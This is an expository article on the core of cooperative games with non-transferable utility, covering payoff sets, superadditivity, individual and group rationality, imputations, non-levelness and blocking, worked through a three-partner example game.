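# The core of cooperative games with non-transferable utility: individual rationality, group rationality and the grand coalition

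## Players, coalitions and payoff sets

A cooperative game is a model of what groups of players can achieve by acting together. The encyclopedia entry *Cooperative Games* (2017) bases its definition on binding agreements, meaning that players who form a coalition can commit themselves to what they have agreed. Non-cooperative game theory does not assume this, so each player chooses alone and keeps a promise only when there is an incentive to do so. A cooperative model records which outcomes each group could bring about for its own members and omits most of the detail about who does what. The theorist then works out which outcomes the players might settle on.

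The players form a finite set N. Any non-empty set of players is a coalition, including a single player and N itself, which is called the grand coalition. The model describes outcomes only by payoff vectors, which list one number per player, and a higher number means that the player likes the outcome better. The core is one long-standing answer to where the players might settle. It consists of the payoff vectors that the grand coalition can achieve and that no coalition can improve on for every one of its members. Checking whether a payoff vector is in the core therefore requires knowing what each coalition could achieve by itself. In some games a single number per coalition is enough to describe this, while other games require a set of payoff vectors for each coalition.

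### When one number is enough

In a game with transferable utility, or TU game, each coalition S has a total v(S) that its members can divide as they like. Kaneko and Wooders (2004), in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, trace this to two separate assumptions. The first is that the rules of the game let players pay each other money. The second is that each player's preferences can be represented by a utility function of the form u_i(x) + m_i, where x is what the players do together and m_i is the money that player i receives or, if negative, pays out. An extra unit of money then adds one unit of utility for every player, regardless of x and of how much money the player already has.

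The two assumptions together give the single number. Suppose the members of S choose a joint action x and then make payments among themselves. The payments cancel out, so the members' utilities add up to the sum of the u_i(x), no matter who paid whom. Let v(S) be the largest sum that any joint action yields. The members can reach every division of v(S) by shifting money, but they can't exceed that total, so a payoff vector is feasible for S exactly when its entries add up to at most v(S). This also requires players to have enough money for the payments needed for any such division. Kaneko and Wooders warn against the common misreading that players transfer utility itself rather than money, or that v(S) compares one person's well-being with another's.

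If either assumption fails, the total no longer describes what the coalition can do. Kaneko and Wooders consider three voters who choose between x and y by majority. Alternative x is worth 10 each to voters 1 and 2 and nothing to voter 3, while y is worth 15 to voter 3 and nothing to the others. If voters may pay each other, the grand coalition has a total of 20 to divide. It can reach (5, 5, 10), for example, if the voters choose x and voters 1 and 2 each pay 5 to voter 3. If the rules forbid such payments, only (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15) are possible, even though the voters' preferences are the same.

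Transfers can also be possible but costly. In *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games*, Bludov and Musin (2025) imagine two people who work together, but only one can receive the payment, and a bank charges a fee to transfer part of it to the other. Suppose the payment is 100 and the fee is a flat 5. The pair has 100 in total if the recipient keeps everything and 95 if the recipient transfers any of it, so the total depends on how they divide the payment.

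Sometimes players have nothing they can transfer to one another. *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (Martínez Mori and Toriello, 2025) gives an example in which three bus riders each pay a one-dollar fare, and the fares are the transit agency's only income. The long line A serves all three riders. The short, cheap line B serves only riders 2 and 3, whose two dollars would be enough to run it frequently. Each way of spending the money gives each rider a certain quality of service, and riders 2 and 3 cannot transfer any of the benefit of their frequent service to rider 1.

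### From a number to a set

In these cases, a coalition can choose among several payoff vectors. A game with non-transferable utility, or NTU game, therefore assigns to each coalition S a set V(S) of the payoff vectors that S can secure for its members. For a coalition of bus riders, V(S) contains what each service plan they could pay for with their pooled money is worth to each member. In a market, V(S) comes from the ways a coalition can redistribute its members' goods. Deriving V(S) from the strategies of a non-cooperative game is harder, because what a coalition can secure may depend on what the outsiders do.

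The three-partner game shows the difference between a payoff set and a total. Each of three players can work alone and get 1. Any two can work together, but their payoffs are unequal and cannot be transferred. When 1 and 2 team up, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 2. When 2 and 3 team up, player 2 gets 3 and player 3 gets 2. When 3 and 1 team up, player 3 gets 3 and player 1 gets 2. Each player therefore does better in one partnership than in the other.

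The set V({1,2}) contains (3, 2) and every pair of payoffs that gives neither player more. Drawn in the plane, it is the quarter-plane below and to the left of the point (3, 2). If the two could share their rewards freely, they would have a total of 5, and their set would be all (x₁, x₂) with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5, everything on one side of a straight line. That is the general pattern: a TU game is an NTU game in which every V(S) is a half-space,

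V(S) = {x : the sum of x_i over the members i of S is at most v(S)}.

The name "non-transferable" is a little misleading, because the class includes games in which players can transfer payoff. Kaneko and Wooders make the same point about the older label "games without side payments".

Kalai (2007) observes in *Games in Coalitional Form* that the members of a coalition in a TU game stand in symmetrical positions, so only the relative strength of the coalitions matters. An NTU game can also express differences in strength within a coalition, which are lost when a half-space replaces a more particular set. The half-space x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5 is symmetric in players 1 and 2, whereas in V({1,2}) player 1 can get 3 but player 2 can never get more than 2. However, Kaneko and Wooders call the NTU game a heavy mathematical tool. They consider it well suited to general questions, such as whether a core exists,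 but advise that a specific situation is often easier to study directly.

### Where the idea came from

The theory of games with transferable utility (TU) came first, set out by von Neumann and Morgenstern in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. According to Hart's *Classical Cooperative Theory I*, they proposed to measure a coalition by what it can guarantee itself when everyone outside plays against it. They already used the core, but Gillies first defined it explicitly in the 1950s, for TU games only. Kalai credits Shapley as well. Nash analyzed two-person bargaining without transfers in 1950.

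Aumann and Peleg (1960) introduced the general NTU game in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments*. They cite a 1953 abstract in which Shapley and Shubik had already looked beyond money by studying games with ordinal utilities, which only rank outcomes. Aumann (1961) extended the core to the new games in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, and credited the basic ideas to joint work with Peleg. He made v(S) a set because the number v(S) in the classical theory serves only to determine which payoff vectors S can achieve. Where no number can do this, the set of achievable vectors can be used directly.

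### What the payoff sets have to satisfy

An arbitrary collection of sets would be of little use, and most authors impose much the same conditions on V(S).

V(S) must be closed, which means that it contains its boundary. If player 1 could get 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on but never 1, player 1 would have no best payoff alone. With closed sets, each player i has a best payoff alone, which is the maximum of V({i}). This is the reservation payoff b_i, and it equals 1 for every player in the three-partner game.

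V(S) is also comprehensive, meaning that if it contains a payoff vector, it also contains every vector that gives no member more. The usual justification is free disposal, since players can always throw payoff away. Saad, Han and colleagues (2009), in *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks*, instead suppose that members can reach the lower payoffs by changing their strategies. Under either assumption, including these vectors is harmless because they give no coalition a new way to do better. Comprehensiveness also makes "S can achieve x" equivalent to "S can achieve at least x", and a coalition can make all its members strictly better off than at x exactly when its part of x lies in the interior of V(S).

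The next condition is that the part of V(S) in which every member gets at least the reservation payoff must be bounded. Suppose V({1,2}) put no upper limit on player 1's payoff so long as player 2 got no more than 2. Then the pair could always raise player 1's payoff without pushing player 2 below what player 2 earns alone. The condition rules this out but allows TU games, whose half-spaces are unbounded. The half-plane x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5 contains points like (1000, −995), but the part that gives both players at least 1 is a triangle with corners (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4). Together with closedness, boundedness ensures that a continuous quantity, such as one member's payoff, attains a maximum over this part of V(S). Kaneko and Wooders add that the part must not be empty, so that a coalition can at least match what its members get alone.

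Convexity is the condition on which authors differ. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Aumann, Kalai, and Saad and colleagues assume that every V(S) is convex. Kalai relates this assumption to lotteries: if a coalition can toss a coin between two plans, and players judge a lottery by its average payoff, then the midpoint of the two payoff vectors is also feasible. Kaneko and Wooders leave convexity out of their definition, as do Bludov and Musin. Convexity is worth assuming only when needed, because it can depend on how payoffs are scaled. If the payoff numbers only rank outcomes, a player's scale can be stretched without changing the player's preferences, but this can make a convex set non-convex. The other conditions still hold after any continuous, order-preserving rescaling whose range is all the real numbers.

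The notation for V(S) differs between papers. Some authors place V(S) in R^S, the space with one coordinate for each member of S. Kalai uses this convention, as does the recent *Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems* (2026). Others place it in R^N, with a coordinate for every player, and let the outsiders' coordinates take any value, which makes the set a cylinder. Aumann did this in 1961, and *Non-emptiness of the Fuzzy Core for Exchange Economies with Discontinuous Utility* (2026) follows the same convention. For the pair {1,2}, the cylinder consists of all (x₁, x₂, x₃) with x₁ ≤ 3 and x₂ ≤ 2, so it contains (3, 2, 1000). The set places no restriction on player 3's payoff, so this does not mean that players 1 and 2 can get 1000 for player 3. An advantage of cylinders is that the sets of different coalitions lie in one space and can overlap. Bludov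 and Musin use both, writing V(S) for the set in R^S and U(S) for its cylinder.

### Superadditivity and the "canonical" game

Nothing so far connects the set of one coalition with that of another. The most common link is superadditivity, the condition that two disjoint coalitions, once merged, can still achieve whatever they could achieve apart. For a TU game it is an inequality between totals:

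v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) whenever S and T have no member in common.

For an NTU game, the same idea becomes an inclusion between sets, V(S) × V(T) ⊆ V(S ∪ T). If S can secure x for its members and T can secure y for its own, the merged coalition can secure both at once. In cylinder notation, which Aumann used, the inclusion is U(S) ∩ U(T) ⊆ U(S ∪ T). For half-spaces, it reduces to the inequality between totals.

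Saad and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that members of a large coalition can always go back to acting as they did before. This defence is sound if merging takes no time or money, but a large group that has to spend either on coordination may do worse than its parts. Saad and colleagues put games where this spending is needed in a separate class. Bludov and Musin consider a related condition natural in some settings but do not include it in their definition. Under this condition, N can achieve whatever the coalitions in any partition of the players can achieve.

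Saad and colleagues call a game "canonical" if it meets three requirements, one of which is superadditivity. The game must also be in characteristic form, which means that what a coalition can do depends only on its members. (In partition form, {1,2,3} might do better or worse depending on whether players 4 and 5 have joined forces.) Finally, the analysis must centre on the grand coalition, asking whether it is stable, what it gains when cooperation costs little or nothing, and how to share the gains fairly. This last requirement concerns the analyst's question, so a game with the same sets V(S) could be canonical in one paper and not in another. The label comes from a tutorial for communications engineers, which presents it as part of a "novel classification" alongside coalition formation games and coalitional graph games. Most game theorists just say "NTU games", and Kalai says "a game".

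### Four versions of the three-partner game

In the three-partner game, the sets for single players and pairs are fixed, and only V(N) is left to specify. Superadditivity requires V(N) to include (3, 2, 1), because {1,2} can secure (3, 2) and player 3 can secure 1. It likewise requires (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3). Version A includes only what superadditivity requires, and the other three versions each add something to V(N).

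| Version | What the grand coalition can do | Its best payoff vectors |
|---|---|---|
| A | Let one pair work while the third player works alone | (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) |
| B | As in A, or hold a lottery over the three plans | All weighted averages of the three vectors in A |
| C | As in A, or carry out a joint plan | The three vectors in A, and (2.5, 2.5, 2.5) |
| D | As in A, or carry out a different joint plan | (3, 3, 1), (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) |

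In every version, V(N) also contains every vector below those listed. The plan (3, 2, 1) is still available in version D, but it is no longer listed in the last column because (3, 3, 1) gives player 2 one more and the other two players the same.

All four versions are superadditive. In each, V(N) is closed and comprehensive, and the part of it above the reservation payoffs is bounded. V(N) is convex only in version B. The point (2.8, 2.1, 1.1) lies a tenth of the way from (3, 2, 1) to (1, 3, 2), but no plan in A, C or D gives all three players that much. In version B the players treat their payoffs as averages over the lottery, so each can expect 2 if the three plans are equally likely.

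Lotteries are still much more restrictive than transfers. The payoffs in every version A plan total 6, as do those in every lottery over these plans. If the players could divide that 6 freely, they could also agree on (4, 1, 1), but no lottery in version B gives any player more than 3.

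## Individual rationality, group rationality and imputations

V(N) contains every payoff vector the grand coalition can achieve, including many that its members would never agree to. In version A of the three-partner game, it contains (3, 2, 0), although player 3 would do better working alone, and (0, 0, 0), which all three players could improve on at once. Individual rationality removes vectors that give a player less than that player could get alone, and group rationality removes those that all the players could improve on together. The core also excludes vectors that a coalition of intermediate size could improve on for all its members.

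### What a player can refuse alone

Player i can refuse any payoff below the reservation payoff b_i, the endpoint of the half-line V({i}). This endpoint doesn't exist if V({i}) is empty or the whole real line. Bhattacharya (2025), in *A look back at the core of games in characteristic function form*, excludes both cases by definition, as do Peleg and Sudhölter (2015), in *On Bargaining Sets of Convex NTU Games*. In 1961 Aumann allowed them and let b_i be plus or minus infinity. A lone player has nobody to exchange payoff with, so one number describes V({i}) even when utility is not transferable.

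A payoff vector x is individually rational if x_i ≥ b_i for every player i. The vector (3, 2, 1) is individually rational even though player 3 gets only what working alone would bring. The set of individually rational vectors starts at the point b = (b_1, …, b_n) and has no upper limit. In the three-partner game even (1000, 1000, 1000) is individually rational, though no plan yields payoffs close to that. Some authors, including Bhattacharya, therefore count only vectors in V(N) as individually rational.

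### From a sum to a frontier

For TU games, Saad and colleagues call a payoff vector group rational if its entries add up to v(N). Suppose there are three players and v(N) = 6. The vector (2, 2, 1) leaves one unit over, and giving each player a third of it would make everyone better off. If the entries added up to more than 6, the players could not achieve the vector. The equation therefore ensures that the vector is feasible and that the players distribute all of v(N).

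An NTU game has no total v(N), but the reasoning behind the equation still applies. A payoff vector is group rational if it belongs to V(N) and no other vector in V(N) gives every player strictly more. The players can all improve on a vector in V(N) exactly when it lies in the interior, so the group rational vectors are the boundary points of V(N), which economists call its frontier. In a TU game the frontier is the plane x_1 + … + x_n = v(N), so the general definition reduces to the equation.

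On a frontier of any other shape, the sum of the payoffs varies from point to point. In version C of the three-partner game, (2.5, 2.5, 2.5) and (3, 2, 1) are both group rational, but the payoffs add up to 7.5 in the first and 6 in the second. Moving from (3, 2, 1) to (2.5, 2.5, 2.5) would lower player 1's payoff by half a unit, and the other two players cannot compensate player 1 out of their gains.

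The sum also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. The three plans of version A tie at 6, but multiplying one player's payoffs by 10 breaks the tie without changing anyone's preferences. If player 1's payoffs are multiplied, the plans become (30, 2, 1), (10, 3, 2) and (20, 1, 3), with sums of 33, 15 and 24, so the first plan has the largest sum. If player 2's payoffs are multiplied instead, the sums are 24, 33 and 15, so the second plan has the largest sum.

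*An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (Aumann, 1983) includes an axiom called scale covariance. If a different utility function represents the same real outcomes, a solution should select the same real outcomes. TU games allow less rescaling, because changing one player's scale alone would break the common link between money and utility.

The tests for individual and group rationality compare a player's payoff only with other payoffs of the same player, so any rescaling that preserves each player's ranking leaves both unchanged. Other parts of cooperative game theory need more information. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, argued that a useful value theory for bargaining cannot rely on rankings alone, since bargainers have to decide how badly they want something as well as what they want.

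### Weak and strong efficiency

Group rationality in this sense is weak Pareto efficiency, which rules out a vector only if another vector in V(N) gives every player more. A vector in V(N) is strongly Pareto efficient if no other vector in V(N) gives some player more and no player less. Every strongly efficient vector is also weakly efficient, but a weakly efficient vector need not be strongly efficient.

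In version A, (1, 1, 1) gives each player what they would get alone. Each of the three plans leaves one player at 1 (player 3 in (3, 2, 1), player 1 in (1, 3, 2) and player 2 in (2, 1, 3)), so no plan is better for all three players and (1, 1, 1) is group rational. It is not strongly efficient, because (3, 2, 1) gives players 1 and 2 more without giving player 3 less. In version B, (1, 1, 1) is no longer group rational, because an equal lottery over the plans gives everyone more, at (2, 2, 2). The joint plan in version C also stops (1, 1, 1) from being group rational, but the one in version D does not, because (3, 3, 1) still leaves player 3 at 1.

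The vector (3, 1.5, 1) in version A is weakly but not strongly efficient. The three players cannot all gain, because player 1 already has 3, the most that any plan offers, but player 2 could have 2 instead of 1.5 without making anyone else worse off. The same is true of (3, 2, 1) in version D, because (3, 3, 1) is available. The only strongly efficient vectors in version A are the three plans themselves, while its weakly efficient vectors form a surface.

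Neither group rationality nor individual rationality implies the other. In version A, (3, 2, 0) is group rational, again because player 1 cannot get more than 3, but it gives player 3 less than the reservation payoff of 1. In version B, (1, 1, 1) is individually rational but not group rational.

Authors use "efficient" and "Pareto optimal" differently. Hart calls every boundary point of V(N) "efficient (or Pareto optimal)", and Bhattacharya uses "Pareto-efficient" in the same weak sense. Peleg and Sudhölter call these points weakly Pareto optimal and reserve "Pareto optimal" for the strong version. The weak version fits the core better because a coalition blocks a payoff vector only if all its members would gain.

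### Imputations and the two-player picture

An imputation is a payoff vector that is individually rational and group rational. Bhattacharya uses the symbol I(N, V) for the set of all feasible individually rational vectors, while Peleg and Sudhölter use it for the set of imputations only.

Aumann drew the two-player case in the first figure of his 1961 paper, with player 1's payoff on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical axis. The individually rational region lies above and to the right of the point (b_1, b_2), bounded by a horizontal and a vertical line through that point. The imputations are the part of the frontier inside this region. In Aumann's drawing they form a broken line with a horizontal segment, then a downward-sloping one, then a vertical one.

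Suppose, for example, that both reservation payoffs are 1, and that the broken line runs from (1, 4) to (2, 4), then to (5, 2), then down to (5, 1). On the level stretch, player 2 gets the maximum of 4, while player 1 gets between 1 and 2 and could have 2 without reducing player 2's payoff. On the vertical stretch, player 1 gets the maximum of 5, while player 2 gets between 1 and 2 and could have 2 without reducing player 1's payoff. A gain for one player requires a loss for the other only on the sloping stretch, including its two ends, so this stretch contains the strongly efficient imputations. With two players, the only coalitions are the two individuals and the pair, so the whole broken line is also the core.

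The lengths of the broken line's segments depend on how far the players can exchange payoff. If two players can divide a total of 5 freely and each can get 1 alone, the imputations form a single sloping segment from (1, 4) to (4, 1). In the game consisting only of players 1 and 2 from the three-partner game, the players cannot exchange payoff at all. The imputations run horizontally from (1, 2) to (3, 2) and then vertically down to (3, 1), with no sloping segment between.

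In version A with all three players, no plan gives everyone more than 1, so every feasible vector that gives each player at least 1 is group rational and therefore an imputation. These vectors form three rectangles that meet at (1, 1, 1), like a floor and two walls in the corner of a room. In one rectangle, player 3 gets 1, player 1 gets between 1 and 3, and player 2 gets between 1 and 2. The corner opposite (1, 1, 1) is the plan (3, 2, 1), and the other two plans are the corresponding corners of the other two rectangles.

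### Non-levelness

Many authors assume that frontiers have no level or vertical stretches, a condition known as non-levelness. In Bhattacharya's formulation, if a vector on the boundary of V(S) is changed by lowering the payoff of one or more members and raising nobody's, the new vector must lie in the interior of V(S). The coalition can then find an alternative that gives all its members more than the new vector does.

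Under non-levelness, weak and strong efficiency coincide. Suppose x is weakly but not strongly efficient in V(N). Then some feasible y gives at least one player more than x and nobody less. This y must lie on the boundary of V(N), because otherwise everyone could gain from y, and so from x as well. But lowering some of the payoffs in y gives x, so non-levelness places x in the interior of V(N), where everyone can gain, which contradicts the weak efficiency of x.

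In his 1983 paper, Aumann imposes non-levelness only on V(N) and treats it as a technical assumption, "a familiar regularity condition in game theory". It ensures that the weights his solution attaches to the players' utilities are all positive. He adds that a stronger efficiency axiom would make it unnecessary.

Bhattacharya objects that the condition has some transferability "implicitly smuggled in", and compares two couples. The first couple shares a household and an income. If they can earn 10 together and split it (6, 4), lowering person 1's share to 5 leaves one unit unclaimed, and (5.5, 4.5) is better for both than (5, 4). Non-levelness is natural here because income is divisible. The second couple is on a date. Suppose the most they can enjoy it is 6 and 4 respectively. At (5, 4), person 2 is already at the maximum, so nothing they do can make both better off. People on a date also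 do not normally pay each other for lost enjoyment. Requiring (5, 4) to be an interior point would assume a means of exchange that the couple does not have.

Bhattacharya's main examples are hedonic games, in which a player's payoff depends only on who else is in the coalition. Each V(S) then has a single best vector and contains everything below it, like V({1,2}) in the three-partner game. Economists use hedonic games to study matching. No hedonic game with a coalition of two or more players satisfies non-levelness. The three-partner game also fails to satisfy it, whatever V(N) contains, because (3, 2) and (3, 1.5) both lie on the boundary of V({1,2}). Voting can cause the same difficulty. For example, a majority of judges at a gymnastics competition can choose the winner, but a judge who dislikes the choice gets no compensation.

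Non-levelness does not require full transferability, as an example that Peleg and Sudhölter take from Asscher shows. Each player gets 0 alone, and a pair can achieve any (x_1, x_2) that satisfies three inequalities:

x_1 + x_2 ≤ 210, x_1 + 3x_2 ≤ 450 and 3x_1 + x_2 ≤ 450.

Above the reservation payoffs, the boundary runs from (0, 150) through (90, 120) and (120, 90) to (150, 0). Between (90, 120) and (120, 90), one player gains a unit for each unit the other gives up. From (90, 120) towards (0, 150), player 1 gives up three units for each unit player 2 gains. From (120, 90) towards (150, 0), player 2 gives up three units for each unit player 1 gains. The players can always transfer utility, but not always one-for-one, so the game satisfies non-levelness without being a TU game. Bhattacharya borrows the term "imperfectly transferable" utility for such cases.

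The objection is therefore right that the assumption excludes games in which players at some point have no means of exchange at all. These games best fit the name "non-transferable". Tilting the two flat sides of V({1,2}) very slightly would satisfy the condition, but (3, 1.5) would then lie in the interior of the set, however slight the tilt, and would no longer be weakly efficient.

A theorem can also depend on non-levelness. Peleg and Sudhölter study bargaining sets, which disregard an objection if other players can answer it with a suitable counterobjection. They prove that two such sets equal the core for certain convex games that satisfy non-levelness. They then use a game built from a voting paradox to show that one of these equalities can fail without non-levelness. In this game, the vector (1, 1, 0) belongs to the bargaining set but not to the core. It is weakly efficient even though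 the players could also achieve (2, 2, 0), which is better for players 1 and 2 and no worse for player 3.

### When imputations exist

Hart assumes that a game has imputations. For a TU game, this means that v(N) is at least the sum of the v({i}), so the total covers every player's reservation payoff. In Knight's online textbook chapter *The Core*, three adventurers, Ren, Azel and Quinn, win 1,000 gold coins together but would each win nothing alone. Any division of the 1,000 coins without negative shares is an imputation, including (350, 450, 200) and (1000, 0, 0). The vector (1100, −100, 0) also adds up to 1,000, but it is not an imputation because Azel gets less than the 0 coins Azel would win alone.

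In an NTU game, the corresponding condition is that the grand coalition can achieve b, the vector of reservation payoffs. This is necessary for an imputation to exist. An imputation gives every player i at least b_i, and V(N) is comprehensive, so if V(N) contains an imputation it also contains b. Aumann gives an example, which he calls "highly pathological", in which the condition fails. Each of two players can guarantee 0 alone, but every outcome they can reach together leaves both below 0.

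Superadditivity rules out such cases. Player 1 can secure b_1 and player 2 can secure b_2, so {1,2} can achieve (b_1, b_2). Adding the remaining players one at a time in the same way shows that b belongs to V(N). With the cylinder notation of his 1961 paper, Aumann needs only one step, because b lies in every single player's cylinder and, by superadditivity, V(N) contains the intersection of these cylinders.

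If b is feasible, an imputation exists because the part of V(N) above the reservation payoffs is closed and bounded. Raising all payoffs from b at the same rate therefore leads to a last feasible point. This point is individually rational because it gives every player at least b_i. It is also group rational, because if some feasible vector gave everyone strictly more, comprehensiveness would make a point further along the path feasible. In the three-partner game, the path leads from (1, 1, 1) to (2, 2, 2) in version B and to (2.5, 2.5, 2.5) in version C. In versions A and D it stops at (1, 1, 1), which is already on the frontier.

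A different construction, which maximizes the sum of payoffs over the feasible vectors that give every player at least b_i, always gives a strongly efficient imputation. A maximum exists because this set of vectors is closed and bounded. If another feasible vector gave one player more and nobody less, it would also be individually rational and have a larger sum, which contradicts maximality. In version D this selects (3, 3, 1). The sum still has no meaning of its own here and is only a tool for finding a point. Changing the units may change which vector is selected, but the new vector will also be strongly efficient. In version A the three plans tie, and multiplying player 1's payoffs by 10 breaks the tie in favour of (3, 2, 1).

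### Two meanings of "group rational"

Some texts use "group rational" for a different condition. Airiau's 2012 lecture notes, also titled *The Core*, call a payoff vector in a TU game group rational when the members of every coalition S, not only the grand coalition, together receive at least the coalition's worth, v(S). The notes then define the core as the set of group rational imputations. This definition would puzzle readers who use the term as Saad and colleagues do, because for them every imputation is already group rational.

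Neither meaning of group rationality implies the other. In Knight's example, Ren and Azel can win 900 coins without Quinn, but the division (350, 450, 200) gives the two of them only 800 in total. This division is group rational for Saad and colleagues, because it adds up to 1,000, but not for Airiau. The vector (1000, 1000, 1000) satisfies Airiau's condition, because it gives every coalition more than it could win by itself, but it adds up to 3,000 coins and the three adventurers have only 1,000. Knight avoids the ambiguity by calling the condition on every coalition "coalitional rationality".

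## Blocking and the definition of the core

Knight's coalitional rationality compares what the members of a coalition receive with the number v(S). In an NTU game, the set V(S) replaces that number. A coalition S blocks a payoff vector x if V(S) contains a vector that gives every member of S strictly more than x does. The core is the set of vectors in V(N) that no coalition blocks.

In version A of the three-partner game, the pair {1,2} blocks (2, 1, 3), because together players 1 and 2 can get 3 and 2 instead of 2 and 1. Player 3 would fall from 3 to 1, but outsiders' payoffs do not matter for blocking. Players 1 and 2 would also prefer 10 each, but they cannot block (2, 1, 3) with that alternative because they cannot reach those payoffs. In Aumann's statement of the definition, every member of the coalition must prefer the alternative, and this preference must not be "idle", meaning that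 the coalition can achieve at least its own part of the alternative.

Terms for blocking vary. Aumann says that one vector "dominates" another via S, while *Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints* (2014) calls the coalition and its better vector an "objection". Shapley (1972), in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments*, writes of outcomes that a coalition can "improve upon". His wording is perhaps the clearest, because S has a better alternative to x, not a veto over it.

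The grand coalition N must be among the coalitions that can block. In version C, no single player or pair blocks (2.2, 2.2, 2.2), because each pair has a member who can get at most 2 in it. All three players together block it with (2.5, 2.5, 2.5). If N could not block, the core would contain vectors such as (2.2, 2.2, 2.2), even though all the players could get more by acting together.

### Cutting the core out of V(N)

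Because payoff sets are comprehensive, S blocks x exactly when x lies in the interior of the cylinder U(S). Bludov and Musin therefore write the core as a set difference:

core = V(N) \ ⋃ int U(S), where the union runs over all coalitions S.

The core is what remains of V(N) after cutting away the interior of each coalition's cylinder. For the pair {1,2} in the three-partner game, this removes every vector with x₁ < 3 and x₂ < 2, whatever player 3 gets. It doesn't remove vectors on the cylinder's boundary, such as (3, 1.5, 1), because the pair cannot give player 1 more than 3. Each coalition requires one cut, so three players require seven cuts and twenty players require more than a million.

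*Non-emptiness of the Fuzzy Core for Exchange Economies with Discontinuous Utility* begins instead by defining the core as V(N) minus the interior of W, the union of all the cylinders. For arbitrary sets, this could remove more points than removing the interior of each cylinder separately. For example, 1 is an endpoint of both [0, 1] and [1, 2], but it is an interior point of their union.

Payoff sets can't meet in this way because they are comprehensive. Suppose x is in the interior of W. Then for some small δ > 0, W also contains the vector obtained by adding δ to every payoff in x. This higher vector belongs to the cylinder U(S) of some coalition S. U(S) also contains everything below the higher vector, including a small ball around x, so x is in the interior of U(S) and S blocks it. The two definitions therefore agree, and the core is the part of V(N) that lies on the boundary of W, the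 union of the cylinders.

### Core vectors and imputations

Every core vector is an imputation. Let x be in the core. If x_i were less than b_i for some player i, then {i} would block x, since player i can get b_i alone. So x is individually rational. The grand coalition doesn't block x either, so no vector in V(N) gives every player strictly more than x does. This means x is also group rational.

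Some papers, including the 2014 paper on mixed-integer constraints, define the core as the set of imputations to which there is no objection. This gives the same set, because a single player or the grand coalition would block the excluded vectors anyway. A game without imputations therefore has an empty core.

With two players, every imputation is also in the core, as in Aumann's two-player picture, because the only coalitions are the individuals and N. With three players, an imputation may lie outside the core. In version A, for example, (3, 2, 1) is an imputation, but {2,3} blocks it because it can give 3 to player 2 and 2 to player 3.

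Individual rationality also limits which part of each payoff set can affect the core. *Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems* sets every reservation payoff to zero and notes that the core then depends only on the non-negative part of each V(S). Any vector with a negative payoff is blocked by the player who would receive it. To block one of the remaining vectors, a coalition must offer each of its members more than zero. In the three-partner game, where the reservation payoffs are 1, only the rectangle in V({1,2}) with opposite corners (1, 1) and (3, 2) affects the core.

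### Comparing totals and comparing payoffs

In a TU game, V(S) is a half-space, and its interior contains the vectors whose entries for S add up to strictly less than v(S). A coalition therefore does not block x exactly when

the sum of x_i over the members i of S is at least v(S).

In a TU game, a coalition S cannot block a payoff vector exactly when its members' payoffs sum to at least v(S). For S = N, this condition and feasibility imply that the payoffs sum to exactly v(N), which is group rationality. The general definition therefore reduces to the usual TU core.

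Saad and colleagues illustrate the inequalities with a majority game. Three players divide voting power. One player alone has none, any two together win 2/3, and all three win 1. In the core, each pair must receive at least 2/3:

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2/3, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2/3 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2/3.

Each player appears in two of these inequalities, so adding them gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 2. The three payoffs add up to 1, so the left side equals 2 and each inequality must hold with equality. Each pair therefore receives exactly 2/3, and the player outside the pair gets 1/3. The core contains only (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

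Saad and colleagues point out that a coalition compares total payoffs in a TU game but each member's payoff in an NTU game. At (2, 2, 2) in the three-partner game, players 1 and 2 receive a total of 4 but could earn 5 as a pair. With transfers, they would block (2, 2, 2), for example by taking 2.5 each. Without transfers they can't, because player 1 gets the entire gain and player 2 still gets 2.

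For the same reason, a coalition in an NTU game has no single measure of the strength of its complaint. In a TU game, the measure is v(S) minus the members' total payoff. The lecture notes *The Core* call this difference the excess, and equivalently define the core as the set of payoff vectors at which no coalition has a positive excess.

### Solving the three-partner game

The conditions for single players and pairs are the same in all four versions. Each player must get at least 1. The pairs don't block x when all three of these statements hold:

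- x₁ ≥ 3 or x₂ ≥ 2, so that {1,2} does not block
- x₂ ≥ 3 or x₃ ≥ 2, so that {2,3} does not block
- x₃ ≥ 3 or x₁ ≥ 2, so that {3,1} does not block

Each condition can be met in either of two ways, because a pair cannot block if either member already has at least as much as the pair could give that member.

In version A, every feasible vector lies at or below one of the three plans. A coalition that blocks a plan also blocks everything below it, so it is enough to check the plans. The pair {2,3} blocks (3, 2, 1), {3,1} blocks (1, 3, 2), and {1,2} blocks (2, 1, 3), so the core is empty.

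Blocking forms a cycle in this game. Players 2 and 3 would leave (3, 2, 1) for (1, 3, 2), players 3 and 1 would leave (1, 3, 2) for (2, 1, 3), and players 1 and 2 would leave (2, 1, 3) for (3, 2, 1). This is an example of Aumann's observation that domination is usually not transitive. The definition of the core also does not require that a blocking coalition's alternative would itself last. The pair {2,3} blocks (3, 2, 1) even though player 3 could then do better still by leaving player 2 for player 1.

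The lecture notes *Non-Transferable Utility Games (NTU games)* contain a similar game in which players only rank the coalitions they might join. Player 1 likes {1,2} best, then {1,3}, then all three together, and likes being alone least. The other rankings follow the same cycle, so player 2 likes {2,3} best and player 3 likes {1,3} best. The core is again empty. Allowing all three to work together doesn't change this, because every player prefers either pair they could join. In the three-partner game, this option would correspond to a joint plan that gives everyone, for example, 1.5, which every pair would block.

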